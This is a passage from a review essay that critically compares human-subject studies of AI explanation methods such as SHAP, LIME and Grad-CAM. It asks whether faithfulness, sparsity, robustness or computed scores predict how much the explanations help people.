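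Shortening an attribution usually makes it measurably less faithful to the model. *φ-Table* (2025) summarises models with the three, five or seven features that SHAP ranks highest. The summaries generally matched the model better as they grew, often with the largest improvement between three features and five. Readers of the short version cannot see this loss. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), which explains models trained on only five features, did not ask participants whether those features were the most relevant, because participants had never seen the full set.

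These distinctions help explain why two studies appear to conflict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted a model's output better when the model had fewer features. Dinu and colleagues later showed 796 people between 1 and 19 of the most important features and found no evidence that the number mattered. But Dinu and colleagues shortened the explanations without changing the models, so the loss of information could have cancelled any benefit from brevity. They also gave people a different task, deciding which of two models would estimate Airbnb prices more accurately.

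Participants in that task chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% with random numbers, when guessing would give 50%. If people can barely use an explanation of any length, shortening it will not help or harm them much, so the null result is weak evidence against brevity. The success of the two-feature apartment model also gives little support for trimming SHAP's output.

A fair test of shortening explanations would keep the model the same and vary how many of its features people see. It would also need to vary how much information people can take in, because Nofshin and colleagues found in simulations that limiting this changed which property of an explanation was most useful.

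## The view that the useful property depends on the task

Some researchers doubt that any one property is always the most useful. They argue that people need different information for different tasks, so an explanation that helps with one may be useless for another. This could explain why early comparisons of ready-made methods produced no consistent winner.

Hase and Bansal tested five methods in person on 32 undergraduates, using one model that judged film reviews and another that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. LIME improved people's predictions by 11 percentage points for the income model but by only 1 point for the review model. A method that shows a similar known case improved predictions by 10 points in counterfactual simulation, but people did 3 points worse with it in forward simulation. Some of this may be luck, because the two large gains were the only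 significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one on average.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* found a clearer reversal. Some of its Mechanical Turk participants judged whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature rose, while others judged whether a model's training data contained an error. Each display had 20 participants per task, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

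| Display | Accuracy on counterfactual questions | Accuracy at finding the data error |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 67.4% |
| GAM (a model that shows its own curve for each feature) | 45.7% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 48.6% | 40.7% |

The loan model shows why SHAP can fail on counterfactual questions. An applicant who owes £4,000 owes £6,000 less than average, so debt contributes +6 points to the score. More debt would lower the score, but someone who sees the plus sign may think it would raise the score further. LIME fits a linear model near the input, so it would give debt a negative weight, which correctly indicates that more debt lowers the score.

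To create the data error, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age of 38. Participants saw explanations for 1,000 people at once, as scatter plots. A plot of SHAP's contributions by age would probably show the error as a jump at 38.

Which explanation method is best depends on the task. To choose a method for a task nobody has tested yet, researchers need to know which properties the task requires.

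### What people say they want

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 Mechanical Turk workers who owned financial assets. Participants imagined using an AI system for several purposes and, for each one, rated the importance of 12 qualities of an explanation from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for three of the qualities. Stability is another name for robustness, and a compact explanation gives only necessary information.

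| Purpose | Faithfulness | Stability | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing the model | 4.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Finding out what the AI can do | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Making a decision with the AI's help | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

The purpose significantly affected which qualities people valued, which fits the view that the task matters. The kind of application had no significant effect among the experts, who gave similar ratings whether the AI advised on loans, hiring, investments, medical diagnoses or the risk of reoffending. However, faithfulness was at or near the top for every purpose and had the highest average rating overall, so the survey also gives some support to the view that faithfulness comes first.

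People rated compactness 11th of the 12 qualities, but they rated being easy to understand much higher. They may not think a short explanation is always easy to understand.

These are opinions about imagined situations, and people may be poor judges of what helps them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. They found no evidence that participants predicted the model's behavior better when they rated the explanation higher.

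### Why consistency might help

Experimenters have studied robustness less than faithfulness or sparsity, but the argument for it is simple. Suppose two loan applicants differ only by £100 of income, and the explanations attribute one rejection to debt and the other to missed payments. Nofshin and colleagues point out that such varied explanations are hard to remember and can seem to contradict each other. A loan officer would learn little from them that applied to the next applicant.

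Liao and colleagues also describe the argument that stability matters when people want to learn about the world as well as the model. A pattern that disappears after a tiny change in the input is unlikely to be a real pattern in, for example, who repays loans. But they note that the model may be unstable, in which case stability conflicts with faithfulness. A stable explanation would then hide that the model treats similar applicants differently, which an auditor would want to know.

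Explanations can also be too consistent. An explanation that is the same for every applicant can't show why a bank accepted one and rejected another. Nofshin and colleagues cite a study by Jesus and colleagues in which experts liked LIME's explanations least because they varied least from case to case.

### Simulated users

Testing every property on every task would take many participants, so some researchers first run the tests with software instead of people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* describes a method called SimEvals, which gives a machine-learning model the same information a participant would see, trains it on cases with known answers, and then tests it on new ones. If the model can't learn the task from a display, the display probably lacks the information a person would need.

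After 16 practice cases, the simulated user answered 94.5% of the counterfactual questions correctly with LIME and no more than 56% with any other display. It found the data error every time with SHAP or GAM, and 76% of the time with LIME. The same displays also worked best for people, but the best human averages were only 69% and 67%. The simulated results therefore show how useful a display could be, but they don't predict how much people would get out of it.

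The paper also compares simulated users with Hase and Bansal's participants on forward simulation. This comparison is looser because the human scores appear to be averages over both forward and counterfactual simulation.

Nofshin and colleagues weakened their simulated users to imitate human limits. Each user was a decision tree that applied at most two yes-or-no tests, such as whether the weight on a certain feature was above some number. They trained it on only ten practice cases and rounded the numbers it received to one significant figure. For forward simulation, one version received the full weighted sum of the features, and another received a sum of only the two features with the largest weights, to represent a person with little time or patience for arithmetic.

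These simulated users tried four types of attribution:

- Faithful attributions described the model as accurately as possible near each input.
- Sparse attributions had only two non-zero weights, which could change from case to case.
- Robust attributions gave the same full list of weights for every case.
- Sparse and robust attributions gave the same two non-zero weights for every case.

Nofshin and colleagues ran the simulation on 18 combinations of three tasks, three models and two versions of the simulated user. In ten of these, some types of attribution led to better answers than others. They chose four of the ten to test on people.

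### The experiment with alien patients

To keep differences in people's trust in AI from affecting the results, Nofshin and colleagues never mentioned an AI to participants. They presented the attributions as the opinions of an "alien researcher" and gave each task its own story.

In forward simulation, participants diagnosed aliens as healthy or sick. In counterfactual simulation, they judged whether a patient's risk score had gone up or down after one measurement changed. In the forbidden-feature task, the law banned doctors from using an alien's glow to make a diagnosis, and participants judged whether a doctor had used it. The fourth task was forward simulation with a countdown on the screen.

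Each of the 156 people who passed the comprehension check did one task with one type of attribution, which left 7 to 13 people in each of the 16 groups. They studied ten cases with correct answers, wrote down a strategy, and then answered 30 test questions with the attributions still visible.

The simulation predicted 17 differences between pairs of attribution types. Among all participants, 7 of the 17 were statistically significant. When Nofshin and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the better-scoring half of each group, 13 were significant. No significant result went against a prediction. The table shows how the types predicted to do best compared with the others.

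| Task | Expected to do best | All participants | Top half of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | Faithful | Beat all three other types | Beat all three other types |
| Counterfactual simulation | Robust | Beat sparse only | Beat all three other types |
| Forward simulation | Faithful and sparse, equally | Faithful beat sparse and robust | Faithful beat both robust types; sparse beat neither |
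| Forward simulation with a countdown | Sparse | No significant differences | Beat all three other types |

Only the forbidden-feature result was equally clear in both analyses. The evidence that other tasks call for other properties comes mostly from the top half.

### Finding a forbidden feature

The model in the forbidden-feature task switched between four sets of weights, depending on one measurement. A forbidden feature often had a small weight, for example 0.05. The sparse attributions kept only the two largest weights and set the rest to zero, so a doctor who had illegally used glow could appear innocent. One participant noticed this during training and doubted the alien researcher, who had given glow a weight of zero even when the doctor had broken the law.

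The robust attributions, including those that were also sparse, failed for a different reason. They gave glow the same weight for every patient, whether or not the doctor had used it, so they could not help anyone tell the cases apart.

With a faithful attribution, participants only had to check whether the number beside glow was zero, and nine people described this strategy. They did better than the simulated users, which had learned from the ten practice cases to look for a weight above some threshold greater than zero, so they missed the smallest violations.

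This is good evidence that people can use a faithful attribution to find a forbidden feature, and that cutting an attribution to its top two features can hide one. But the attributions in this task were unusually easy to read. Many real attribution methods give every feature at least a tiny weight, so an employee who checked for zeros would conclude that every model uses the forbidden feature. The employee would instead have to decide how large a weight is suspicious, and the experiment did not test whether people can do this.

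### Predicting the effect of a change

The model in the counterfactual task combined a straight trend for each measurement with rapid waves. It resembles the earlier example of *x* + 0.1 sin(20*x*), where the local slope at *x* = 0.157 is negative even though raising *x* by 0.5 raises the output. A robust attribution follows the trend, so it correctly shows whether the output will rise or fall.

The changes in the experiment could be much larger than the waves. In one example, an alien's core temperature fell by 15. The trend for core temperature had a slope of 20, so this fall lowered the risk score by 300 along the trend, while the waves could shift the score by at most 10 in either direction. Even if the trend had a slope of only 1, as it did for some measurements, a change of 15 would move the score by 15, which is more than the waves could. For changes of this size, the direction of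 the trend always gives the right answer.

The exact local slope, by contrast, indicates the direction of the trend little better than chance. For a measurement with a trend of 20, the local slope is 20 + 100 cos(20*x*), which is negative about 44% of the time. For the measurements with shallow trends, it has the wrong sign almost half the time.

A person could therefore get every such question right by correctly reading the robust attributions, but not by correctly reading the faithful ones. Somewhat surprisingly, participants given robust attributions did not do significantly better overall than those given faithful ones. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the result also suggests that many participants did not work out how to use the attributions.

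Tadesse and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the experiment, later cited it as showing that people do better at counterfactual reasoning with robust explanations than with faithful ones, but this is true only of the top half.

### Arithmetic against the clock

Forward simulation required the most arithmetic. In one example with the countdown, an alien had a core temperature of 90, a glow of 40, an antenna length of 20 and a hearing score of 100. The attribution gave these measurements weights of −0.13, −1, 0.6 and 0.5. To predict the diagnosis, a participant could multiply each measurement by its weight and add up the results:

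(−0.13 × 90) + (−1 × 40) + (0.6 × 20) + (0.5 × 100) = 10.3

A positive total meant that the alien was healthy. The suggested time for this patient was 13 seconds. Someone who used only the two largest weights, −1 and 0.6, as a shortcut would get −28 and wrongly answer "sick". A sparse attribution would show only the −1 and the 0.5, which give a total of 10 and the right answer. This is why the simulated users with limited arithmetic did better with sparse attributions.

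However, the 0.6 on antenna length did not describe how the model worked, because antenna length only determined which of two other measurements the model used. Nofshin and colleagues had replaced zero weights with 0.6 or −0.6 in the faithful attributions because the most faithful attribution for this model was already sparse. The longer attribution therefore contained distracting numbers that a reader could safely ignore. In a typical model, the extra weights would carry some information, which a sparse attribution would lose. The experiment shows at most that people in a hurry benefit when a display omits irrelevant numbers.

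It also doesn't clearly show that hurrying made the difference. Sparse attributions beat faithful ones in the top half when there was a countdown, and the two types did not differ significantly without it. But two gaps of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold, and Nofshin and colleagues did not test whether the countdown changed the gap.

They suggest that time pressure may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether short explanations help with forward simulation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted a model's outputs better when it had two visible weights than when it had eight, while other researchers stressed faithfulness. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the Poursabzi-Sangdeh study did not put participants under time pressure, and it changed the model as well as the explanation.

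A simpler explanation for the poor results of the two robust types in forward simulation is that they described the model badly. By the paper's measurements, the weighted sum gave the same answer as the model for about 93% of inputs with the faithful attributions and 96% with the sparse ones, but only 66% with the robust ones and 60% with those that were both sparse and robust. Even participants who calculated the sum perfectly would often have predicted the model's answer wrongly with the robust types. So the forward-simulation results mainly repeat the finding of Baer and colleagues that people predict a model worse when its explanations are less faithful.

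### Looking only at the top half

Nofshin and colleagues analysed the top half separately because scores seemed to fall into two clusters. This was clearest in forward simulation with the countdown, where some people got nearly all 30 questions right and others got about 15, as if they were guessing. People who never worked out how to use an attribution can't show which attribution is more useful, and including them makes real differences harder to detect.

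But selecting people by their test scores makes false alarms more likely. If the type of attribution made no difference and scores followed a bell curve, a standard test at the 5% level would give a false alarm one time in 20 with whole groups, but about one time in nine with only the top half of each group. Selection makes the scores within each group more similar, so the test underestimates the uncertainty in the difference between groups. At stricter levels, the false-alarm rate grows by an even larger factor.

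This probably does not explain away all the top-half results. With five people in each group, an ordinary rank test can give a *p*-value below 0.01 only if almost everyone in one group scored higher than everyone in the other. Several of the differences had *p*-values that low, so they must have been large, but it is uncertain how many people they apply to.

The cut at the median also doesn't separate people who had learned the task from people who were guessing. If three of ten people had learned it, the top half would include two guessers, and if eight had, it would leave out three people who had learned it. Written strategies would have been a better basis for selection, because participants wrote them before the test. However, Nofshin and colleagues report that people found reasonable strategies more often when the attribution had the helpful property. Selecting by strategy would also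 hide part of that benefit, which a developer wants to know about, so the analysis needs to include all participants to capture it.

### Questions chosen to reveal a difference

Other design choices also made the study more likely to find differences. Nofshin and colleagues built the models so that the properties would conflict, and chose four of the ten combinations in which simulated users had done better with some types of attribution than with others. They also used the simulation to choose the test questions. Simulated users had answered ten of these correctly with the type expected to do best, and ten incorrectly with that type. On the other ten, the type of attribution made no difference.

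People's results on the last two sets could have contradicted the simulation, and no significant result did, which supports the simulation. But the size of the differences depends on this mixture of questions, so a bank could not assume that its employees would benefit as much from a faithful attribution on ordinary applications.

Nofshin and colleagues say they chose simple models to produce strong signals, so they could check whether the simulation detects conflicts between properties when they exist. They think finding no conflict in a simulation of some other setting would also be useful, since nobody would then need to choose between the properties. They see simulated users as a way to decide what to test, not as a replacement for people, and accept that detecting subtle differences may take larger samples.

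The experiment tests this method better than it shows which property suits which task. It included only one model per task, so it cannot separate the effects of task and model. In the simulations, sparse attributions also did well on the forbidden-feature task when the model used one feature at a time, because they were then perfectly faithful. Whether auditors, for example, need faithful explanations rather than sparse ones therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

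### Did robustness itself help?

The counterfactual task provides the experiment's main evidence for robustness, but the attributions that did best there were also the most accurate about the trend. Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the robust attributions for this model are more "globally" faithful. They measured faithfulness within 0.05 of each input, where the robust attributions scored about as badly as the sparse ones. The questions could involve a change 300 times larger, and over that distance the attributions labelled faithful were the misleading ones.

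People may therefore have benefited from an accurate description of large changes rather than from consistency. Researchers could test this by comparing attributions that describe the trend equally well but vary by different amounts from case to case.

Another possibility, suggested by Nofshin and colleagues, is that the robust attributions were easier to ignore because they never changed, which left people free to study the measurements. Some people in the robust group did well with written strategies that did not mention the attributions. They wrote down rules, such as which measurements raise the risk score and which lower it, that they had apparently worked out from the training cases. People who saw faithful or sparse attributions could have done the same but did so less often.

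If so, robust attributions helped partly by not interfering with people's own reasoning. The written strategies can't settle this, because a person who has seen the same weights ten times may remember them as a rule and no longer think of them as the researcher's advice. A group without attributions would have shown how well people could do from the training cases alone. Nofshin and colleagues did not include one because they had chosen tasks that they thought required an explanation, but people who seemed to ignore theirs still succeeded at the counterfactual task, so that task may not have required one.

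A small change to the questions could also have reversed the result. If a measurement had changed by 0.01 instead of 15, the waves would usually have mattered more than the trend. The exact local slope would then have given the right direction almost every time, and the trend only slightly more than half the time. The task would still have been counterfactual simulation with the same model, but the faithful attributions would have been the useful ones. To determine which property people need, a designer therefore has to know both that the task is counterfactual simulation and how large a change people will ask about.

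## The view that computed scores do not predict human benefit

Some researchers think a developer cannot find the most useful attribution method by computing scores for several candidates and picking the one that scores best. They accept that a score may measure a real property of an explanation, but deny that ranking methods by score also ranks them by how much they help people. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, gave an early version of this view after finding that scores computed without people neither ranked methods consistently nor reflected how useful the explanations were. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most published comparisons of attribution methods involve no people. If this view is right, those comparisons are a poor guide to usefulness.

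### Useful for one task, useless for another

For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk to predict image classifiers' answers in three tasks. The husky task used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. The leaf task used two plant families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart. The fox task used red foxes and kit foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because the model often confused the two.

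Each participant studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Heatmaps appeared only on the images being studied. After screening, about 240 people remained in each task, or roughly 30 in each of eight groups. Six groups saw heatmaps from different attribution methods, one saw none, and one saw a placebo that marked visually striking parts of the image without using the model.

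Colin and colleagues measured the benefit of each method with a ratio:

Utility = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them

In the husky task, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 82.5% over the three tests, and people who had studied without heatmaps averaged 61.6%. This gives Grad-CAM a Utility of 1.34, where 1 means no benefit.

| Heatmap | Husky task | Leaf task | Fox task |
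|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly in the husky task, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so in the leaf task. No method helped in the fox task.

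Saliency, which marks the individual pixels that affect the output most, tied for last place among the real methods in one task and for first place in another. Colin and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the size of the image features the model uses. When a model uses a whole snowy background, Saliency shows it as scattered dots that are hard to recognise as one region. In the leaf task, the model seemed to use veins and edges, which dots can mark well but Grad-CAM's broad blobs cannot.

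The leaf results are too close together to establish a full reversal. Utilities of 1.13 and 1.10 correspond to accuracies of 84.8% and 82.6%, and with 30 people per group answering 21 questions each, chance would often produce a 2-point gap. The ratio also has less room to rise when a task is easy. People without heatmaps already averaged 75.2% in the leaf task, so even perfect scores would have given a Utility of only 1.33. It is clearer that Grad-CAM's 17-point lead over Saliency in the husky task did not carry over to the leaves.

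Nguyen and colleagues found that a method's usefulness can also depend on the mix of cases. They had 320 laypeople decide whether an AI had labelled images correctly. Everyone saw the AI's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with that label. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best support the AI's answer) or from a program that outlines the most prominent object without using any information about the AI.

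| What people saw besides the label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar images did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps, and results did not differ significantly among the three types of heatmap. On dog breeds, people shown similar images or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people shown only the AI's confidence. The AI had mislabelled about two thirds of the test images, and half of these errors occurred because the researchers had altered the pixels to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, better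 than any group judging dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the results for unaltered images by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. With this weighting, people shown similar images did best on dogs, scoring 82.9%, slightly above the 81.1% of a rule that accepts any label above a set confidence. People shown heatmaps did worse than the rule. On ImageNet, people shown heatmaps beat the rule by 6 to 8 points, and people shown only the confidence score beat it by about half as much. The heatmap that did not depend on the AI also produced a gain in the 6 to 8 point range, so part of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the AI.

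The type of explanation may matter more than the choice of heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with 11 machine-learning researchers, who averaged 76.7% with similar images and 68.0% with Grad-CAM, though only five or six people used each. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with such heatmaps, found that other types of explanation usually outperformed the heatmaps. A faithfulness score for heatmaps does not measure whether another type of explanation would help users more.

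### Whether the scores pick the useful methods

Colin and colleagues compared Utility with faithfulness, measured by a deletion score, and found a weak relationship that was, if anything, negative. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this score. An insertion score and another faithfulness measure did not predict Utility any better. Low faithfulness also did not explain why heatmaps failed to help in the fox task, since they scored about as well there as in the other tasks.

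They also tested whether more complex heatmaps were less useful, measuring complexity by how much a standard image format could compress each heatmap. Simpler heatmaps were much more useful in the husky task. The leaf results were inconclusive, and complexity did not explain the failure on foxes either.

A third measure predicted Utility better. It estimates how similar people would find the regions that a heatmap marks in images of one class and those it marks in images of the other. A heatmap can show that a model relies on a fox's ears without showing whether it uses their width, shape or colour. If the ears of both species look alike, knowing where to look helps little. Across the 18 combinations of method and task, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.75 between similarity and Utility.

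This is evidence against using faithfulness scores to predict usefulness, but not against all computed scores. The 18 combinations come from only three tasks, though, and much of the correlation comes from the foxes, which combine high similarity with low Utility. Colin and colleagues also suggest that heatmaps stop helping above some level of similarity, but in their own results Integrated Gradients still helped significantly on leaves with a similarity of 0.411, at least as high as that of any method on foxes.

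Nguyen and colleagues compared three scores with human accuracy image by image. The scores measure whether a heatmap falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Correlations with accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both image sets.

These correlations are weak evidence about faithfulness, because an AI may use parts of the image outside the box. They also cover only images that the AI labelled correctly, so they can't show whether people catch its mistakes. The accuracy figures for single images were also very noisy. Each group had about 32 people, who each judged 30 of the 450 images, so only about two people judged each image with a given heatmap.

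If true accuracy averages 75% and varies between images with a standard deviation of 15 points, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.23 with two answers per image. The result for Grad-CAM on ImageNet is therefore compatible with a fairly strong relationship. The results near zero are harder to explain this way, but they are still compatible with a modest relationship.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) includes scores for faithfulness, sparsity and robustness. The researchers showed 166 people, mostly graduates in information and communication technology, heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which mainly traces edges. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants estimated how often the model was right about such images and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

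Grad-CAM helped most. People who saw it misjudged the model's accuracy by 18.1 points on average, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Yet Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven scores, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one. The faithfulness scores were inconsistent, with Grad-CAM best on insertion and Guided Backpropagation best on deletion and monotonicity. Grad-CAM would also come first on about two of the seven scores if the top method for each were chosen at random. But three methods are too few to distinguish useless scores from mediocre ones.

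Kares and colleagues then tested, within each method, whether people made better judgements about the model on objects whose heatmaps scored better. Of the 21 associations, 12 were significant. By their count, five were in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one. For example, less robust heatmaps were associated with better judgements for Grad-CAM and LIME.

Two of the seven unexpected associations may result from a misreading of one score. Kares and colleagues took a low score for sparseness to mean that a heatmap was concise. Quantus, the software library they used, calculates sparseness with a Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of the importance. Their other measure of conciseness gave exactly the reverse of their sparseness ranking for the three methods, as it would if they had read sparseness backwards. With the direction corrected, seven associations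 would be as expected and five would not.

The remaining associations are also weakly supported. Everyone in a group judged the same 12 kinds of object, so each score took only 12 values, but the analysis treated every person's answer as separate evidence about the score. If people found one kind of object easy to judge, perhaps because the model nearly always recognised it, that kind alone could create a significant association with any score on which its heatmaps happened to be unusual.

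### Eight versions of SHAP in one display

Heatmap methods differ in appearance as well as in score. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, removed most of the difference in appearance by showing every explanation in the same bar chart. They compared eight versions of SHAP that differ only in what replaces a feature when the method treats it as absent. As in the loan example, the choice of replacement can change which feature has the largest contribution.

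The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases of possible fraud, credit risk, low income or risk in pregnancy. The study used a within-subjects design and included cases without explanations. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, decided whether there was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds than without an explanation. For clarity, it means higher odds than for the average explanation.

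| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from other cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
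| Values from cases altered to get another output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

Several versions raised confidence, but none reliably raised accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a danger of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without making better decisions.

The results for clarity best support this view. The version that used zero had the best deletion score, but people found it the most confusing. The version that used cases with outputs in a chosen range was the sparsest and had the best insertion score, but people found it the second most confusing. A developer who chose by any of these three scores would have picked an explanation that people disliked.

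Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether the scores of individual explanations predicted people's responses to them. None of the scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. They did not run this test for accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people made better decisions when an explanation was more faithful. Lower confidence can also be a benefit if an explanation makes people rightly doubt a poor recommendation.

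Every chart showed the four features with the largest contributions, whether the model had six features or 54, so the sparsity result also has little to do with the length of an explanation. A sparse attribution would typically look like one or two long bars and some short ones, and a less sparse one like four bars of similar length. People may feel more confident when several features seem to support a decision, but the experiment did not test whether they prefer four bars to twenty.

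The accuracy results are imprecise too, with standard errors of 0.14 to 0.23. For the version that used similar cases, which raised confidence most, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy odds ratio is about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, this version could have lowered their accuracy to 67% or raised it to 81%, and either change would matter to a bank. The eight estimates also differ by roughly as much as chance would produce. If the versions were equally useful, no score could have predicted which was best.

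*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for explanations that describe what would have to change to alter an output. Seven computed scores correlated only weakly with ratings from 167 people, and combining more scores did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. The study has similar limits, because with 25 or 30 explanations per dataset it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, and it measured opinions about explanations, not decisions made with them.

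### Too little difference in score

Baer and colleagues, who think faithfulness matters, reply that the heatmap studies compared methods whose scores often differed little, which statisticians call restricted range. Height helps in basketball, but it may hardly correlate with points scored among professional players because nearly all of them are tall.

In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, accuracy fell by 14.6 points as overlap fell from 100% to 70%, or about half a point of accuracy for each point of overlap. Suppose faithfulness has exactly this effect, and a study compares six attribution methods. Suppose also that everything else, including the look of the heatmaps and chance differences between participant groups, shifts each method's average accuracy by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table compares six methods spread evenly over a wide range of faithfulness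 with six spread evenly over a narrow one.

| Faithfulness of the six methods | Effect on accuracy, lowest to highest | Typical correlation | Chance of a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 100% | 15 points | about 0.7 | less than 1% |
| 85% to 90% | 2.5 points | about 0.2 | about one in three |

Faithfulness helps people equally in both rows, but the study with the narrow range would often make it look useless or even harmful. With only six methods, a correlation must also exceed 0.81 to be significant, so even the study with the wide range would detect the effect only about half the time. Recruiting more people would reduce the random error in each method's average, but it would not add methods or remove the other differences between them.

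It is hard to say how narrow the range of scores was in the real studies. In Kares and colleagues' comparison, insertion scores ran only from 0.85 to 0.90, but deletion scores ran from 0.07 to 0.13, so the worst was nearly twice the best. Nobody has worked out how much overlap, in Baer and colleagues' sense, either difference corresponds to. Restricted range is therefore a plausible but unestablished reason for the missing correlations.

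### Differences in appearance

Restricted range weakens a correlation, but it does not systematically reverse it. The weak negative relationship that Colin and colleagues found could be due to chance, or it could arise because faithful heatmaps are sometimes harder to read. Suppose one method is 10 points more faithful than another, which raises people's accuracy by 5 points, but its heatmaps are speckled, which lowers their accuracy by 8. People would be 3 points less accurate with the more faithful method, even though its faithfulness helped them.

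The husky results fit this pattern, since smooth heatmaps from Grad-CAM helped far more than dots from Saliency. The heatmaps also differed in presentation. Kares and colleagues followed common practice by laying Grad-CAM's colours over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and Guided Backpropagation had none. Every group saw the original photographs above the heatmaps, but people with Grad-CAM did not have to match the two pictures themselves. Kares and colleagues accept that this could partly explain why Grad-CAM did best.

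Neither argument justifies using scores to choose between finished methods. A developer who adopts a method gets both its speckles and its faithfulness, and needs to know their combined effect. If readability often outweighs the differences in faithfulness between real methods, then ranking them by faithfulness is a bad way to find the most useful one, even though making any one of them more faithful might help.

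### How far the results can be reconciled

The placebo in the study by Colin and colleagues extends the range of faithfulness tested, because it contains no information about the model. In both tasks where heatmaps helped, people did worse with the placebo than with any of the six real methods. In the husky task, the averages were 58.6% with the placebo and 82.5% with Grad-CAM. The placebo also looked different from the real heatmaps, so this is not a clean test of faithfulness, but the result fits the finding of Baer and colleagues that large losses of faithfulness matter. It is quite possible that faithfulness separates good heatmaps from worthless ones but does not predict which of the good ones help people most.

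Nguyen and colleagues' results fit less easily. Their prominent-object heatmap also did not depend on the AI, yet people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. One reason may be that Grad-CAM often highlighted the main object whether the AI was right or wrong, so people in both groups saw much the same picture. People could also recognise many of the objects unaided. Baer and colleagues used artificial curves to prevent this, which makes their experiment a better test of whether faithfulness can help than of how much it helps with familiar images.

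Besides the difference in range, the foxes were harder to interpret than the curves. People could easily tell a peak from a valley once a heatmap led them to the right part of a curve, but those who looked at the right part of a fox still had to work out what the model had detected there. On such a task, even a perfectly faithful heatmap might not help, and a study could vary faithfulness from 55% to 100% without finding an effect.

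## Whether understanding the AI leads to better decisions with it

Attributions have helped people most when they had to predict a model's output. A loan officer working with a model, however, already sees its recommendation and has to decide whether to follow it. Researchers disagree most about whether attributions help with that decision.

### When overriding the AI pays

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A person sees each answer and either accepts or overrides it. If the person overrides a share *r* of the AI's errors and a share *s* of its correct answers, then

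accuracy = 0.8 × (1 − *s*) + 0.2 × *r*

The first term counts the correct answers the person left alone, and the second counts the errors they corrected. The AI alone scores 80%, so the person improves on it only if 0.2*r* is larger than 0.8*s*, meaning *r* is more than 4*s*. Someone who corrects half of the errors and overrides 10% of the correct answers scores 82%. If they override 15% of the correct answers instead, they score 78% and would have done better to accept every answer.

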